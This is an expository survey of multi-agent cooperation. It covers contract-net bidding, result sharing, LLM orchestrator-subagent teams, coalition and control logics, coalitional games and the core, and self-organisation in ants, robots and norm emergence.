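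In Smith's version, an agent may decline to bid, but its bid is binding because letting winners refuse would require at least one more message per contract. However, a manager that already knows a suitable agent can skip the bidding and send it a contract directly, and that agent may refuse if it gives a reason.

If no bids arrive, the manager cannot tell whether every agent is busy, prefers other tasks or lacks the ability. It can ask the agents to reply immediately with the reason. If they are busy, it waits and announces the task again. If none qualifies, it can loosen the conditions for bidding.

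Smith lets the designer decide how to describe tasks and rank bids, and considers the contract net protocol best suited to problems that break into fairly independent parts. Durfee and colleagues add that the managers must already know how to divide the task and integrate the results. The protocol then matches tasks to agents well, even though nobody has a list of who can do what.

### How much to bid

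Sandholm (1993) worked out a rule for bidding, which *Working Together* presents in a simpler form. An agent should bid according to its marginal cost, the extra cost of doing the new task on top of what it has already agreed to do:

μᵢ(T | Sᵢ) = cᵢ(Sᵢ ∪ T) − cᵢ(Sᵢ)

Here Sᵢ is the set of tasks agent i already has, T is the new set, and cᵢ gives the cost to agent i of a set of tasks. Bidding is rational if the agent can cover the marginal cost.

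Suppose agent A's delivery round costs 10 and would cost 12 with a new parcel, so its marginal cost is 2. Agent B is idle and would have to make a special trip, so it bids 9. A wins with a bid of 2, and the group spends 12. If B had taken the parcel, the group would have spent 10 + 9 = 19. The marginal cost can be zero, as when someone gives a colleague a lift along a route they were already driving.

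The group finds the cheaper arrangement although the manager sees only two numbers and neither A nor B knows about the other's round. A single planner that knew both rounds would find it too, but in this example bidding saves the group from collecting that information in one place.

Smith's agents were cooperative, but Sandholm's rule also works for self-interested agents. Suppose the parcel is in the manager's own round, and dropping it would save the manager 5. The manager announces a maximum price of 5. B does not bid because its cost is 9, but A bids 2. In Sandholm's tests, the price was halfway between the maximum price and the bid, which is 3.50 here. The manager and A each gain 1.50, and the group's total costs fall by 3.

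An agent with several bids open at once can lose money if it wins more than one. Suppose carrying either of two parcels would add 2 to the cost of A's round, but carrying both would add 9 because they lie in opposite directions. If A bids 2 on each and wins both, it earns 4 and spends 9, and it can't withdraw because its bids are binding. A safe bid assumes the worst combination of wins. Here, that means A also wins the other parcel, so the safe bid on each is 9 − 2 = 7. But A might then lose a parcel that it could have carried for 2.

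Some tasks are worth handing off only as a group. A truck that delivers two parcels to the same village saves almost nothing by dropping one of them but saves the whole detour by dropping both. A manager that announces the parcels one at a time may therefore never find an agent willing to take one for the little it would save, so Sandholm let managers announce tasks in bundles.

He tested the method on a week of real delivery data from five dispatch centres in Finland, owned by two companies, and reports considerable savings. When the centres could have several bids open, they sometimes had to accept deliveries at a loss. When they could have only one announcement and one bid open at a time, each centre's costs fell steadily, but more slowly per round of negotiation.

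### Sharing results

*Working Together* lists four generally accepted benefits of sharing results. Agents can check each other's independent findings, combine partial views into a better overall one, make their results more accurate, and work on a problem in parallel. Shared results can also help an agent predict what others will produce. In the house example, an agent that plans rooms can quickly share a rough kitchen layout so that the plumbing and wiring agents know where to concentrate.

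The oldest scheme for sharing results is the blackboard, a data structure where several specialist programs read and write partial solutions. It may have levels, from raw data up to finished conclusions. Only one program can use the blackboard at a time, so it becomes a bottleneck. Agents can also subscribe to particular events and receive a message when one occurs, but then every agent has to keep track of which events the others subscribe to.

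A blackboard is a memory shared by a group of agents, so it resembles a central service. Durfee and colleagues exclude Hearsay-II, a well-known blackboard program for understanding speech, from their field because its specialists have little knowledge of the overall problem and cannot work outside the system.

Lesser and Lee Erman built a distributed version of Hearsay-II from three modified copies of the system. Each copy received only one stretch of the speech signal, and the copies exchanged only guesses about phrases. They could still produce complete interpretations, even when some messages were lost. In this approach, called functionally accurate cooperation, agents exchange tentative results and compare them to correct errors.

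Exchanging everything does not work for long, however. In a simulated network that tracked vehicles by sound, the nodes could quickly overwhelm each other with tentative results. Corkill and Lesser dealt with this by giving each node areas of interest, which influenced what it worked on and what it sent to whom. A node could still pursue a promising lead outside its areas. But people who understood the task had designed every such structure, so part of what these groups could do came from their designers. Durfee and colleagues list how a network could produce its own structure as an open question.

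Agents that see different parts of the world will sometimes disagree, and Durfee and colleagues describe three ways to handle this. One is to keep disagreement from affecting the result, as the contract net does by relying only on the manager's view. This is simple, but a mistaken manager goes uncorrected. Agents can also negotiate until they agree, which takes messages and time. Finally, designers can build systems that keep working despite inconsistencies, as the speech network did. This reduces communication, but the agents compute more because they produce more wrong partial answers and have to sort them out.

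### Orchestrators and subagents

Today's most familiar design for teams of language models uses an orchestrator, or lead agent. *How we built our multi-agent research system*, a 2025 account by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, describes one such system. The lead agent reads the user's question, plans an approach and creates several subagents, typically three to five at a time. Each subagent searches for information using its own context window (the text a model can take into account at once) and returns its findings to the lead agent, which combines them and decides whether to create more subagents. At the end, a separate agent adds citations.

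These are the classical stages of decomposition, solution and synthesis, and the early problems were also familiar. The lead agent at first gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent looked into the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. The developers then had the lead agent give each subagent an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. They also added rules about team size, because early versions sometimes created 50 subagents for a simple question.

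| | Contract net | Orchestrator and subagents |
|---|---|---|
| Who divides the task? | The manager, and contractors may divide their parts again | The lead agent |
| How does a task find a worker? | Idle agents bid for it | The lead agent creates a worker for it |
| Can a worker decline? | Yes, by not bidding | Normally not |
| Do workers exchange results? | They can, through information messages | No, they report to the lead agent |
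| Who combines the results? | The manager | The lead agent |

Bidding would add little to this system. A manager uses bids to get information it lacks, such as an agent's location, sensors or workload. A newly created subagent has no location and no other work, so it has no such information to report. Bids would become useful if the workers had different tools, existing workloads or different owners.

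A subagent normally cannot refuse its task, so this system, like many orchestrated teams, is closer to a central service than to a distributed collective. Whether information is distributed is less clear, because each subagent reads pages that the lead agent never sees, but the lead agent could open them itself.

The design also shares tasks among subagents without letting them share results or coordinate with each other. The lead agent cannot redirect them while they work and has to wait for the whole batch, so one slow subagent can hold up everything. Anthropic chose this design because it makes coordination simpler, but warns that it suits tasks with many separate directions to explore better than tasks whose parts depend on each other. Multi-agent systems also used about fifteen times as many tokens as a chat, compared with about four times for single agents.

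*Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) compares classical agents with language-model agents more generally. Much of the classical structure survives in language-model systems. Both kinds of system can have central control, no central control or a mixture, and researchers still expect agents in both to act autonomously and take initiative.

The greatest change is in how agents coordinate. A classical agent that wants the price of an item sends a message labeled "request" in a fixed format, while a language-model agent can ask in plain English. Language-model agents don't need to agree on a vocabulary in advance, and they can clear up misunderstandings as they arise. But the receiver has to infer what the sender intends, the same message may produce different responses, and the designer loses the formal guarantees of fixed protocols. Free text also gives attackers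 more places to hide instructions.

Developers often try to get models to cooperate by telling them they are a team of experts that should work together. Bădică and colleagues point out that this approach lacks experimental support. They also note that the tools language models use are often stateless, meaning they keep no record between calls. A shared document that agents can read, edit and lock keeps such a record and so can help them coordinate, much like a blackboard. Their comparison is a review rather than an experiment, and the losses they describe are not inevitable. For example, a designer could use the contract net's fixed labels and let the models write the contents in ordinary language.

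### The cost of larger teams

The effort of coordination tends to grow with the team. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) measured how token use changes as a team grows. The title refers to Frederick Brooks's book about why adding people to a software project can reduce productivity. They had teams of 1 to 32 agents build eight web applications, including an online shop and a library system. The model, instructions and roles, such as product manager and engineer, stayed the same.

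Tokens per agent fell until teams reached about eight agents (six for a cinema booking system), then rose. Wu and colleagues call this low point the optimal team size and attribute the later rise to coordination.

This "optimum" is easy to misread because the total number of tokens rose throughout. Suppose one agent uses 10,000 tokens and eight agents use 4,000 each. The average falls by 60 per cent, but the total more than triples to 32,000. The researchers do not report how good the applications were at each team size, so the results do not show that eight agents do better work than one. They also could not separate the tokens used for coordination from those used for the work itself.

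Wu and colleagues propose a design in which specialist agents communicate mostly through a coordinator. If all agents can talk to each other, eight agents form 28 pairs and 32 agents form 496. If the specialists talk only to the coordinator, a team of eight has 7 links and a team of 32 has 31. However, Wu and colleagues did not test the design at different team sizes, so the claim that it scales better is based on counting links.

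The coordinator design was compared with two existing systems on five applications. It completed 84 per cent of the required functions on average, against 51 per cent for MetaGPT, a framework in which agents play roles in a software company. But it also used about four times as many tokens (7,637 against 1,896) and took almost six times as long, so much of the gain may come from the extra computation.

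Token use was more closely matched in the comparison with Claude Code, the coding agent used as the single-agent example. The coordinator design used 7,437 tokens and completed 85.7 per cent of the functions, while Claude Code used 7,280 tokens and completed 82.0 per cent. The coordinator design took about a third longer. Its own score on an application for borrowing equipment was 78 per cent in one of the two comparisons and 100 per cent in the other, so an average lead of less than four points over five applications is too small to favour either design.

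## The view that ability belongs to coalitions

Wooldridge and Jennings count two people as jointly able to move a couch only if they mutually believe that a particular way of lifting it will work. On the coalition view, such a way only has to exist, so two people who are strong enough together can move the couch even if neither knows it and they have never met.

In *On the Logic of Coalitional Games*, Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge describe this as a change in what researchers modelled. In the 1990s, much of the work on representing agents concerned their beliefs, desires and intentions, while later work concentrated on the powers that agents and groups have in a given environment. Modelling powers is convenient when agents belong to different owners, because an observer can work out what an agent could do from its available moves without knowing how it reasons.

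### What a coalition can ensure

The two best-known logics of this kind are Marc Pauly's Coalition Logic and Alternating-time Temporal Logic (ATL). ATL came out of verification, the work of checking that hardware and software behave as they should. Earlier logics in that field could express that something happens on every possible run of a system, or on some possible run. In *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman added a way to say that certain parts of the system can make something happen however the other parts behave.

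Their model is a game. In each state, every player has a list of available moves, and the moves that all the players choose together determine the next state. In the basic model of an agent, the environment function τ could return several states because the agent did not control everything around it. In the game, whatever one player leaves open depends on the moves of the others. (A modeller can treat chance as one more player.)

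A strategy is a rule that gives a player's next move for every history so far, so it does the same job as the function Ag. A coalition C is any subset of the players. The expression

⟨⟨C⟩⟩φ

means that there is a set of strategies, one for each member of C, such that φ is true on every run in which the members follow them. ATL attaches a time to the condition, as in "⟨⟨C⟩⟩ next φ" or "⟨⟨C⟩⟩ eventually φ". Coalition Logic has only the "next" form.

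For the couch that is too heavy for one agent, "⟨⟨A, B⟩⟩ next moved" is true because A and B can lift it together. "⟨⟨A⟩⟩ next moved" is false because B might wait. The pair therefore has an emergent capability, which in this notation means ⟨⟨C⟩⟩φ is true for the coalition C and ⟨⟨i⟩⟩φ is false for every member i.

The two older kinds of statement are now the extreme cases. ⟨⟨everyone⟩⟩φ means that φ happens on some run, since all the players together can steer the system onto any run, and ⟨⟨nobody⟩⟩φ means that φ happens on every run. So, by the lenient standard of success, the claim that A "can" move the couch alone is really about ⟨⟨A, B⟩⟩.

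Alur and colleagues show why the difference matters with the example of a computer whose processors share memory. The designers wanted to rule out deadlock, a state in which some processor is permanently blocked from a memory cell. In the older logic, they could require only that the processors always be able to cooperate to let processor *a* eventually read and write. This could hold even if the other processors were free to shut *a* out forever. The ATL version requires *a* to have a strategy for eventually reading and writing whatever the others do. Alur and colleagues call the first requirement "collaborative possibility" and the second "adversarial possibility".

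*Cooperation, Knowledge, and Time* (van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2003) lists several general laws that follow from the definition. Suppose two coalitions have no members in common, and one can ensure φ at the next step while the other can ensure ψ. Together they can ensure both, since each can act as it would have alone. So a coalition never loses power by gaining a member. It also follows that if C can ensure φ, the players outside C cannot ensure that φ is false, because otherwise all the players together could ensure a contradiction.

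The reverse does not hold, because a group may be unable to ensure an outcome that the other agents are also unable to prevent. In Van der Hoek and Wooldridge's example, two agents each throw a die, and the number thrown counts as the agent's move. Neither can ensure that the numbers match or that they differ. By the same definition, the two together can ensure a match, which is absurd for real dice. The model treats every move as a choice, so its conclusions about a group depend on how accurately the modeller lists what the agents can really choose.

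### Where the power comes from

Coalition Logic and ATL take the players' moves as given. In 2005, van der Hoek and Wooldridge proposed a more concrete version, the Coalition Logic of Propositional Control, in which an agent's power is its control over certain Boolean (true-or-false) variables. Each variable belongs to one agent, and only that agent can change it. This is close to how software works, where an agent acts by setting and clearing bits.

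*Reasoning about the Transfer of Control* (van der Hoek, Walther and Wooldridge, 2010) illustrates the logic with four agents and eight variables, but two agents and three variables are enough here. Agent 1 controls p and q, and agent 2 controls r. At present p and q are true and r is false.

The basic expression ◇C φ means that the members of C can make φ true by setting their own variables, if nobody outside C changes anything. Formally, if θ is the present assignment of truth values to the variables, some assignment θ′ makes φ true and differs from θ only in variables that C controls. The companion expression □C φ means that φ is true at every assignment that differs from θ only in C's variables, so C cannot make φ false. In the example, □{1} ¬r holds, because r stays false whatever agent 1 does.

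Suppose the goal is "p and r and not q". If we write 1 for true and 0 for false, the values of p, q and r must change from 110 to 101.

| Who acts | What they can reach (p, q, r) |
|---|---|
| Agent 1 alone | 110, 100, 010, 000 |
| Agent 2 alone | 110, 111 |
| Both | All eight combinations |

Neither agent can reach the goal, 101, alone. Agent 1 can make q false but cannot change r, and agent 2 can make r true but cannot change q. Together they can do both, so ◇{1,2}(p ∧ r ∧ ¬q) is true.

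Together, the two lists contain five different combinations, but the pair can reach eight. The other three (101, 011 and 001) are the emergent capabilities, and all of them require both agents to change something. On this account, a group's extra ability comes from combining choices that its members already had.

The couch fits the same scheme. Let a mean "A lifts" and b mean "B lifts", and let each agent control its own variable. The couch moves when a ∧ b is true.

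The logic of control is closely connected to ATL. According to *A Logic of Games and Propositional Control* (Troquard, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2009), users of a verification program for ATL already specify an agent's powers with the keyword "controls", followed by the agent's variables. *On Logics of Strategic Ability Based on Propositional Control* (Belardinelli and Herzig) identifies a class of ATL's game models that has the same expressive power as the logic of control.

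### Ability with the others held still

◇C φ is a weaker claim than ⟨⟨C⟩⟩φ because it only requires that C can bring about φ while the other agents keep doing what they are doing. If B is already lifting, A can move the couch in the sense of ◇, even though B could put its end down at any moment. The difference doesn't matter for "p and r and not q", because neither agent can reach that goal alone in either sense.

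Whether the other agent acts does matter for the goal "p equals r". At present p is true and r is false. Agent 1 can make them equal by clearing p if r stays false, so ◇{1}(p ↔ r) is true. Agent 2 can make them equal by setting r if p stays true, so ◇{2}(p ↔ r) is also true. But if both do this at once, p becomes false and r becomes true, so they still differ.

To get the stronger claim, we can combine the two operators. If D is everyone outside C, then

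◇C □D φ

means that C can choose values that make φ true whatever D then does. Neither agent can do this for "p equals r". Whichever value agent 1 gives p, agent 2 can give r the opposite. Only the pair can ensure that the two are equal.

Reversing the order gives a condition of intermediate strength, □D ◇C φ, which means that whatever D does, C then has a reply that makes φ true. Agent 1 has this ability, because once r is fixed it can copy the value. So whether agent 1 "can" make p equal r depends on whether r stays fixed, who moves last, and whether agent 1 can see r.

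The weak sense is still useful for analysing games, which Troquard and colleagues do by adding preferences to the logic. A standard question about a game is whether a player could do better by changing its move while the others keep theirs, and ◇ expresses this kind of possibility. But the weak sense overstates what a group can be relied on to do, since an agent that has an ability now may lose it because of another agent's move.

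### Handing over control

In the original logic of control, the allocation of variables to agents never changes. Van der Hoek, Walther and Wooldridge wanted to model organisations, where people hand over powers to avoid bottlenecks, and open systems, where agents come and go, so they added an operation in which agent i gives variable p to agent j. The operation is possible only if i controls p, and it leaves p's value unchanged.

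Suppose agent 1 gives q to agent 2. Agent 2 now controls q and r, and since p is already true, it can reach "p and r and not q" by itself, which previously took both agents. Agent 1 can no longer clear q. Together the two agents can still reach the same eight combinations, so the transfer has only moved ability from one agent to the other.

Van der Hoek and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a goal concerns only the values of variables, and not who controls them, then in this logic a coalition can reach it if and only if its members could give all their variables to one member, who could then reach it alone.

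This result gives some support to the view that one central agent can do as much as a coalition, but it depends on the logic's assumption that any agent can receive any number of variables and set them all at once. In practice, a robot with one pair of arms can't take over another robot's grip, and a person with a full inbox gains little from the authority to answer more letters.

Van der Hoek and colleagues distinguish first-order control, the power to set a variable, from second-order control, the power to give that variable to another agent. In the basic version, any agent that can set a variable can also give it away. They point out that human societies often separate the two powers, since someone might authorise an agent to decide on their behalf without wanting it to pass that authority on. They suggest an extension that lists separately who may set each variable and who may reassign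 it.

Some abilities can persist while agents keep transferring control of variables to one another. In one example, a server and two clients share two variables, p₁ and p₂. The server always controls one, and the client with the same number as the other variable controls that one. The server wants the two never to be true at the same time, and the clients want at least one to be true. The server can secure its aim by keeping its variable false, and the clients can secure theirs by making the other variable true. If the server holds p₁, it may swap by giving p₁ to the first client and receiving p₂ from the second. However often they swap, both sides can still secure their aims.

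### Winning plans that nobody knows about

The main objection to the coalition view is that a coalition may have a winning joint strategy without its members knowing it or agreeing on it. By the definition of ⟨⟨C⟩⟩, even the person who does not know the combination of the locked safe can open it, since dialling the right numbers is one of her strategies.

Van der Hoek and Wooldridge added knowledge to ATL. In the extended logic, ATEL, each agent has a relation that links the states it cannot tell apart, and an agent knows φ if φ is true in every state linked to the current one. ATEL also covers common knowledge. It can express that a group is able to achieve something if certain facts are common knowledge among its members, or that agent a can eventually get agent b to know anything a knows.

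But in ATEL the knowledge operators do not restrict the strategies. A strategy may still prescribe different moves in two states that the agent cannot tell apart. Every combination has a strategy that dials it, so in ATEL the person at the safe even knows that she can open it. Later researchers revised the logic to remove such results. One remedy is to allow only strategies that prescribe the same move in states the agent cannot tell apart. However, Alur and colleagues show that when players see only part of the state, no general procedure can decide whether an ATL formula is true.

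*Knowledge and Control* (2011), by van der Hoek, Troquard and Wooldridge, locates the problem precisely. Each agent now has a set of variables it can see as well as a set it controls. In their example, agent 1 controls p and sees nothing else, while agent 2 controls q and sees both. Both variables are true, and agent 1 wants them to differ. Writing K₁ for "agent 1 knows that", two statements come apart:

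K₁ ◇{1}(p ↔ ¬q) is true.
◇{1} K₁(p ↔ ¬q) is false.

Agent 1 controls p, and q must have some value, so agent 1 knows that one of its two options will make the variables differ. But it does not know which one, so whatever it does, it won't know that it has succeeded. Wooldridge and Jennings's definition of ability relies on the same distinction between knowing that some option will work and knowing which one will. An agent may also be able to bring something about without realising it, because it does not know that it controls the relevant variable.

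A group can fail even when its members see everything. Ghaderi, Levesque and Lespérance (2007), in *A Logical Theory of Coordination and Joint Ability*, point out that several joint plans may work and the members may choose incompatible parts. For example, two agents can achieve the goal "p equals r" by both setting their variables to true or both setting them to false. If they must choose at the same moment without talking, one may follow the first plan and the other the second. Coalition Logic still counts the pair as able, as does Wooldridge and Jennings's account of joint ability, which leaves the choice among plans to the later stage of plan formation.

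Ghaderi and colleagues define joint ability by elimination. Each agent starts with every strategy it knows how to follow. Given what the other agents might still do, it drops a strategy if it believes another would succeed in every case where the first does and in at least one more. The agents repeat this until they have no more strategies to drop. The team is jointly able if every combination of the remaining strategies reaches the goal.

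They test the definition on a simple game, which a button makes easier to picture. Pat either presses the button or does not, and then Quinn, who has seen Pat's choice, does the same. Success depends on whether some fact F is true. Quinn knows that Pat knows whether F is true but does not know it herself. The two have no prearranged signals. Consider three goals, each easier than the one before:

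1. If F is true, only Pat presses. If F is false, only Quinn presses.
2. If F is true, Quinn does not press. If F is false, Quinn presses. Pat's choice makes no difference.
3. The same as the second goal, except that if F is false, they also succeed when neither presses.

They can achieve the first goal because Pat knows what to do and Quinn only has to do the opposite. They cannot achieve the second, though it is less demanding, because Pat could press to signal either that F is true or that F is false, and Quinn cannot tell which code Pat is using.

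They can achieve the third because of the elimination. If F is false, Pat is sure to succeed by not pressing, whereas pressing succeeds only if Quinn presses too. So Pat drops every strategy that involves pressing when F is false, and Quinn can work this out. If Pat presses, F must be true, and Quinn should not press. If Pat does not press, they succeed if Quinn does not press either, whether F is true or false. Quinn therefore never presses, and they succeed either way.

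In Coalition Logic, a group that can ensure a goal can also ensure any looser one, and the pair would count as able in all three cases. Ghaderi and colleagues' definition breaks this rule. That seems right for agents who cannot talk, because a looser goal can leave them with more plans to choose between. If they can talk, much of the problem disappears, since Pat only has to say "pressing means true".

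This suggests a limited role for ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ as an upper bound on what the members could do if they knew everything relevant and agreed on a plan. If a coalition has no winning joint strategy, discussion won't help, and it needs another member or another power. Even with a winning strategy, the members may fail for lack of information or agreement. A designer who programs all the agents can choose the plan in advance, but the agents will still have to act on what they can see.

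### Will the coalition form?

Agents that know a winning plan may not want to carry it out. ATL and Coalition Logic do not represent agents' preferences, and Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge devised their logic of coalitional games partly to fill this gap. It can express which outcomes each coalition can choose and how each agent ranks them.

A simpler version gives each agent a set of goals and counts it as satisfied if at least one comes true. Ågotnes, Dunne and colleagues, in *Logics for Coalitional Games*, call a coalition successful if it has some choice that satisfies every member. In one of their examples, agent 1 wants g₁ or g₄ and agent 2 wants g₂ or g₃. One coalition can bring about either g₁ alone, or g₂ and g₃ together, so it can satisfy either agent but not both. If both are members, the coalition is unsuccessful and will not form. A successful coalition may not form either,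 because its members may do better in other coalitions.

When agents can divide what they earn, as with money, the usual tool is a characteristic function v, which gives each coalition S a number v(S) for what it can earn by itself. One way to define v(S) is as the most that S can guarantee whatever the outsiders do, which uses the idea behind ⟨⟨S⟩⟩.

The function is superadditive if merging never costs anything. For any two coalitions S and T with no members in common,

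v(S ∪ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T)

This is the monetary version of the law that separate coalitions can combine their powers. The assumption is natural when the members of a merged group can carry on as before, but it can fail. Ågotnes, Dunne and colleagues give the example of anti-monopoly laws, which forbid some coalitions.

If v is superadditive, the coalition of all agents earns at least as much as any split into smaller coalitions. Whether it holds together depends on how it divides the proceeds. The core is the set of divisions under which no group of members could earn more by leaving. A division is in the core if the shares add up to v(everyone) and the members of every coalition S together receive at least v(S).

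Take three agents. Each earns 0 alone, and all three together earn 9. The outcome depends on what a pair can earn.

Suppose first that a pair earns 6. The conditions are x₁ + x₂ ≥ 6, x₁ + x₃ ≥ 6 and x₂ + x₃ ≥ 6, and adding them gives 2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) ≥ 18. Since the shares add up to 9, the left side is exactly 18, so each pair gets exactly 6. That leaves 3 for the remaining agent, whichever pair we choose, so the only stable division is 3, 3, 3.

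Now suppose that a pair earns 7. The two worst-paid agents in any division of 9 get at most 6 together, so they can always do better by leaving and sharing 7. No division is stable, so the core is empty. The function is still superadditive, and the full group still earns the most, since a pair and a leftover agent earn only 7 in total.

Breaking away does not lead to a stable outcome either. If the three start with 3 each, agents 1 and 2 can leave and earn 3.50 each. Agent 3, left with nothing, can then offer agent 2 a share of 4 and keep 3. That leaves agent 1 with nothing, and it can offer agent 3 an even split of 3.50 each. This can go on forever, and each pair earns 2 less than the three could earn together.

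At the other extreme, if a pair earns nothing, each agent is a veto player, meaning that it belongs to every coalition that can earn anything. Any division of the 9 is then stable as long as nobody's share is negative. Even 9, 0, 0 is in the core, because the two agents with nothing could not earn more by leaving. The core can therefore show that a group is stable without determining how its members will divide what they earn.

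Agents may still cooperate when the core is empty, but no division of the earnings is enough by itself to keep them together. If every pair that broke away had to pay a penalty of 1, it would keep only 6, and 3, 3, 3 would be stable again. Benevolent agents with a single owner would not need the penalty, because they have no earnings of their own to bargain over. For agents with different owners, whether the group can produce the 9 depends partly on rules like this one, which are not included in the list of what each coalition can do.

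## The view that ability arises from simple local interaction

On the coalition view, a group's ability consists in the existence of a winning plan, even if none of its members knows it. The self-organisation view requires no such plan, because members that follow simple local rules produce a result for the whole group even if none of them has it as a goal.

### Cooperation without intent

Wooldridge and Jennings include shared goals in their definition of cooperation. Other researchers disagreed. *On cooperation in multi-agent systems* (Doran, Franklin and colleagues, 1997) records a panel at which three participants each defended a different definition.

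Franklin's version of this view was the broadest. He described robots that drive in a straight line until they meet an obstacle, then back off and set out in another direction. Together they gather scattered pucks. Each robot only carries out its own routine, though an observer would think they were cooperating.

Under Doran's definition, agents cooperate if their actions tend to achieve a common goal that none could reach alone, or if their actions serve other agents' goals as well as their own. So two robots cooperate when they carry an object too large for either, and also when one, building a tower of red bricks, hands a blue brick to another that is building a blue tower. Agents need not intend to cooperate, and their goals may be ones that an observer assigns to them.

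Norman held that agents cooperate only if they intend to act together. Two people painting the same house share a purpose, but if neither knows or cares about the other, they are not cooperating. Similarly, a driver may think the lorry ahead moved to the inside lane out of courtesy, when the lorry driver was only nearing his exit.

Doran's definition seems to count the lorry as cooperating because the move serves both drivers' goals, which is a fair reason to prefer Norman's account of cooperation. Norman accepts that a designer can build agents that lack such intentions but still coordinate effectively towards a goal implicit in their design, and denies only that they cooperate. A group could therefore have an ability without shared goals on any of the three definitions, as long as it reaches the result dependably, which the people who run to the same tree in the rain do not.

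### How ants find the shorter path

Ants and termites coordinate much of their work through marks in the environment, a process the zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé called stigmergy. An insect changes its surroundings, and the change prompts the next action, by the same insect or another. Dorigo, Di Caro and Gambardella add in *Ant Algorithms for Discrete Optimization* that only insects that visit the spot can read the mark, so the information stays local.

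Some termites build pillars from soil pellets mixed with a pheromone, a chemical that other termites can smell. At first they drop the pellets at random. Once a heap reaches a certain size, its smell leads termites to drop more pellets there, which makes it more attractive still. In a review, Bonabeau, Theraulaz and colleagues (1997) point out that if there are too few builders, the pheromone disappears between trips and no pillar grows. Each termite follows the same rule in a small group as in a large one, so adding members gives the group a new ability without changing the members themselves.

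In the best-known experiment with ants, the double bridge, Jean-Louis Deneubourg and his colleagues connected a nest of Argentine ants to food by a bridge with two branches. The ants lay pheromone as they walk and tend to follow paths where it is strong. If the branches are equally long, the ants use both at first. Then a few more ants happen to take one branch, their pheromone attracts others, and most of the colony ends up on it.

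Dorigo and colleagues give a formula that closely matches this behaviour. If U ants have already taken the upper branch and L ants the lower one, the next ant takes the upper branch with probability

P = (U + k)ʰ / [(U + k)ʰ + (L + k)ʰ]

where k is about 20 and h about 2. Suppose that the first ten ants split 6 to 4. The probability is then 26² / (26² + 24²), or about 54 per cent, so the early choices are close to random. If the first hundred split 60 to 40, it is 80² / (80² + 60²), or 64 per cent. New ants now favour the upper branch more heavily than the earlier ones did, so its share grows. If h were 1, the figure would be 57 per cent and the share would tend to shrink.

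When one branch is twice as long as the other, the ants that happen to take the short branch both ways get back first, though no ant compares the lengths. The short branch therefore has its second layer of pheromone while the ants on the long branch are still walking, and the same feedback then draws more ants to it. *Inspiration for optimization from social insect behaviour* (Bonabeau, Dorigo and Theraulaz, 2000) reports that the colony usually ends up on the short branch, as 14 trials showed.

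In 18 further trials, the experimenters opened the short branch 30 minutes after the long one, and the colony stayed on the long one because it already carried too much pheromone. So the colony finds the shorter path only under certain conditions. The black garden ant does better because each ant also remembers roughly where it is heading. An ant on the long branch often notices that it is walking almost at right angles to that direction and turns round. According to the 1997 review, this memory and the trail together let the colony select the short branch reliably.

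Individual Argentine ants may need even less ability than researchers once assumed. *Do Ants Need to Estimate the Geometrical Properties of Trail Bifurcations* describes robots that only wandered and avoided obstacles. They could not detect forks, yet behaved at them much as these ants do. In *Individual Rules for Trail Pattern Formation*, Perna, Granovskiy and colleagues (2012) found that single ants respond to pheromone proportionally, which seems to contradict the formula above, where a small lead has a more than proportional effect. They showed mathematically that the proportional response produces the steeper one if each ant's walking direction also varies at random.

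### Robots that wait for one another

In *Collaboration through the exploitation of local interactions in autonomous collective robotics*, Ijspeert, Martinoli and colleagues put two to six small robots in a round arena 80 centimetres across, with four sticks standing in holes. The sticks are too long for one robot to pull out alone, so a robot that finds one lifts it halfway and holds on. If another robot grips the stick from the opposite side in time, it pulls the stick the rest of the way out. Otherwise the first robot lets go and wanders off.

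The robots have no leader, do not send each other messages, and meet at a stick only by chance. Each can tell from the movement of its own arm whether another robot is holding the same stick.

How often the robots succeed depends largely on how long each one holds a stick while waiting for help. With more robots than sticks, longer waits raise the success rate until it levels off, because at least one robot is always free to help. With fewer robots than sticks, waiting too long lowers the success rate. If the robots never let go, each eventually holds a different stick, and no sticks come out because no robot is free to help.

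For two robots with the same program, the best waiting time was about 30 seconds. In simulation, the pair did about 50 per cent better when one waited 5 seconds and the other 500. The robot with the longer wait then does most of the holding, while the other keeps moving until it comes across the held stick. Two real robots showed a 45 per cent gain, though in a single run, and groups of three and four showed no significant gain.

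With up to six robots, the most available, adding a robot raised both the total number of successful pulls and the number per robot. Ijspeert and colleagues' mathematical model predicts that the total peaks at 11 robots and then falls because of crowding, but they did not test this prediction with real robots. They also simulated robots that call for help with a directional signal. Signaling nearly doubled the success rate of the smallest groups, but the model predicts that it would hurt performance in groups of more than nine, because several robots would answer the same call and get in each other's way.

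Pulling a stick has the same structure as lifting the couch and is an emergent capability in the same simple sense. The experiment adds a way for the lifters to come together without a plan. But each robot's program checks whether another robot has hold of the stick. The designers knew the task needed two robots and wrote the rules accordingly, even though no robot represents the aim of clearing the arena.

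### A colour that nobody chooses

Sometimes a group only needs its members to agree, for instance on which side of a path to walk. *Working Together* notes that designers can write such norms into the agents or let them emerge. A written norm, or social law, is a set of constraints, each a pair ⟨E′, α⟩ that forbids action α in every state in the set E′. A law is useful if agents can still get from any state they need to reach to any other such state. One example in the slides, a traffic law for agents moving on a grid, prevents collisions but can force an agent to take a long detour.

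Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz's T-shirt game shows how a norm can grow. Every agent has a red shirt and a blue shirt and wears one of them. In each round, each agent meets one other, sees its shirt, and decides whether to change. The aim is for everyone to end up in the same colour, but the agents learn nothing about the population as a whole beyond what their update rule allows. The slides give three rules:

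- **Simple majority.** Wear the colour you have seen most often.
- **Simple majority with types.** Agents come in two types, and two agents of the same type share their memories when they meet. Otherwise they follow simple majority.
- **Highest cumulative reward.** Agents can see how often some of the others have matched their partners, and they wear the colour with the most matches.

A simplified form of the simple majority rule shows why a population settles on one colour. Each agent looks at five shirts, puts on the colour it saw most, and starts its count again. If 60 per cent of a large population wears red, the chance that an agent sees at least three red shirts out of five is 68 per cent. About 68 per cent therefore wear red next, then 81 per cent, then 95, and then nearly everyone. If the colours start level, chance puts one slightly ahead, and each step at first nearly doubles its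 lead.

The rule works because agents remember several shirts. If each agent copied the last shirt it saw, two agents in different colours would swap colours when they met, and the number of agents wearing each colour would never change.

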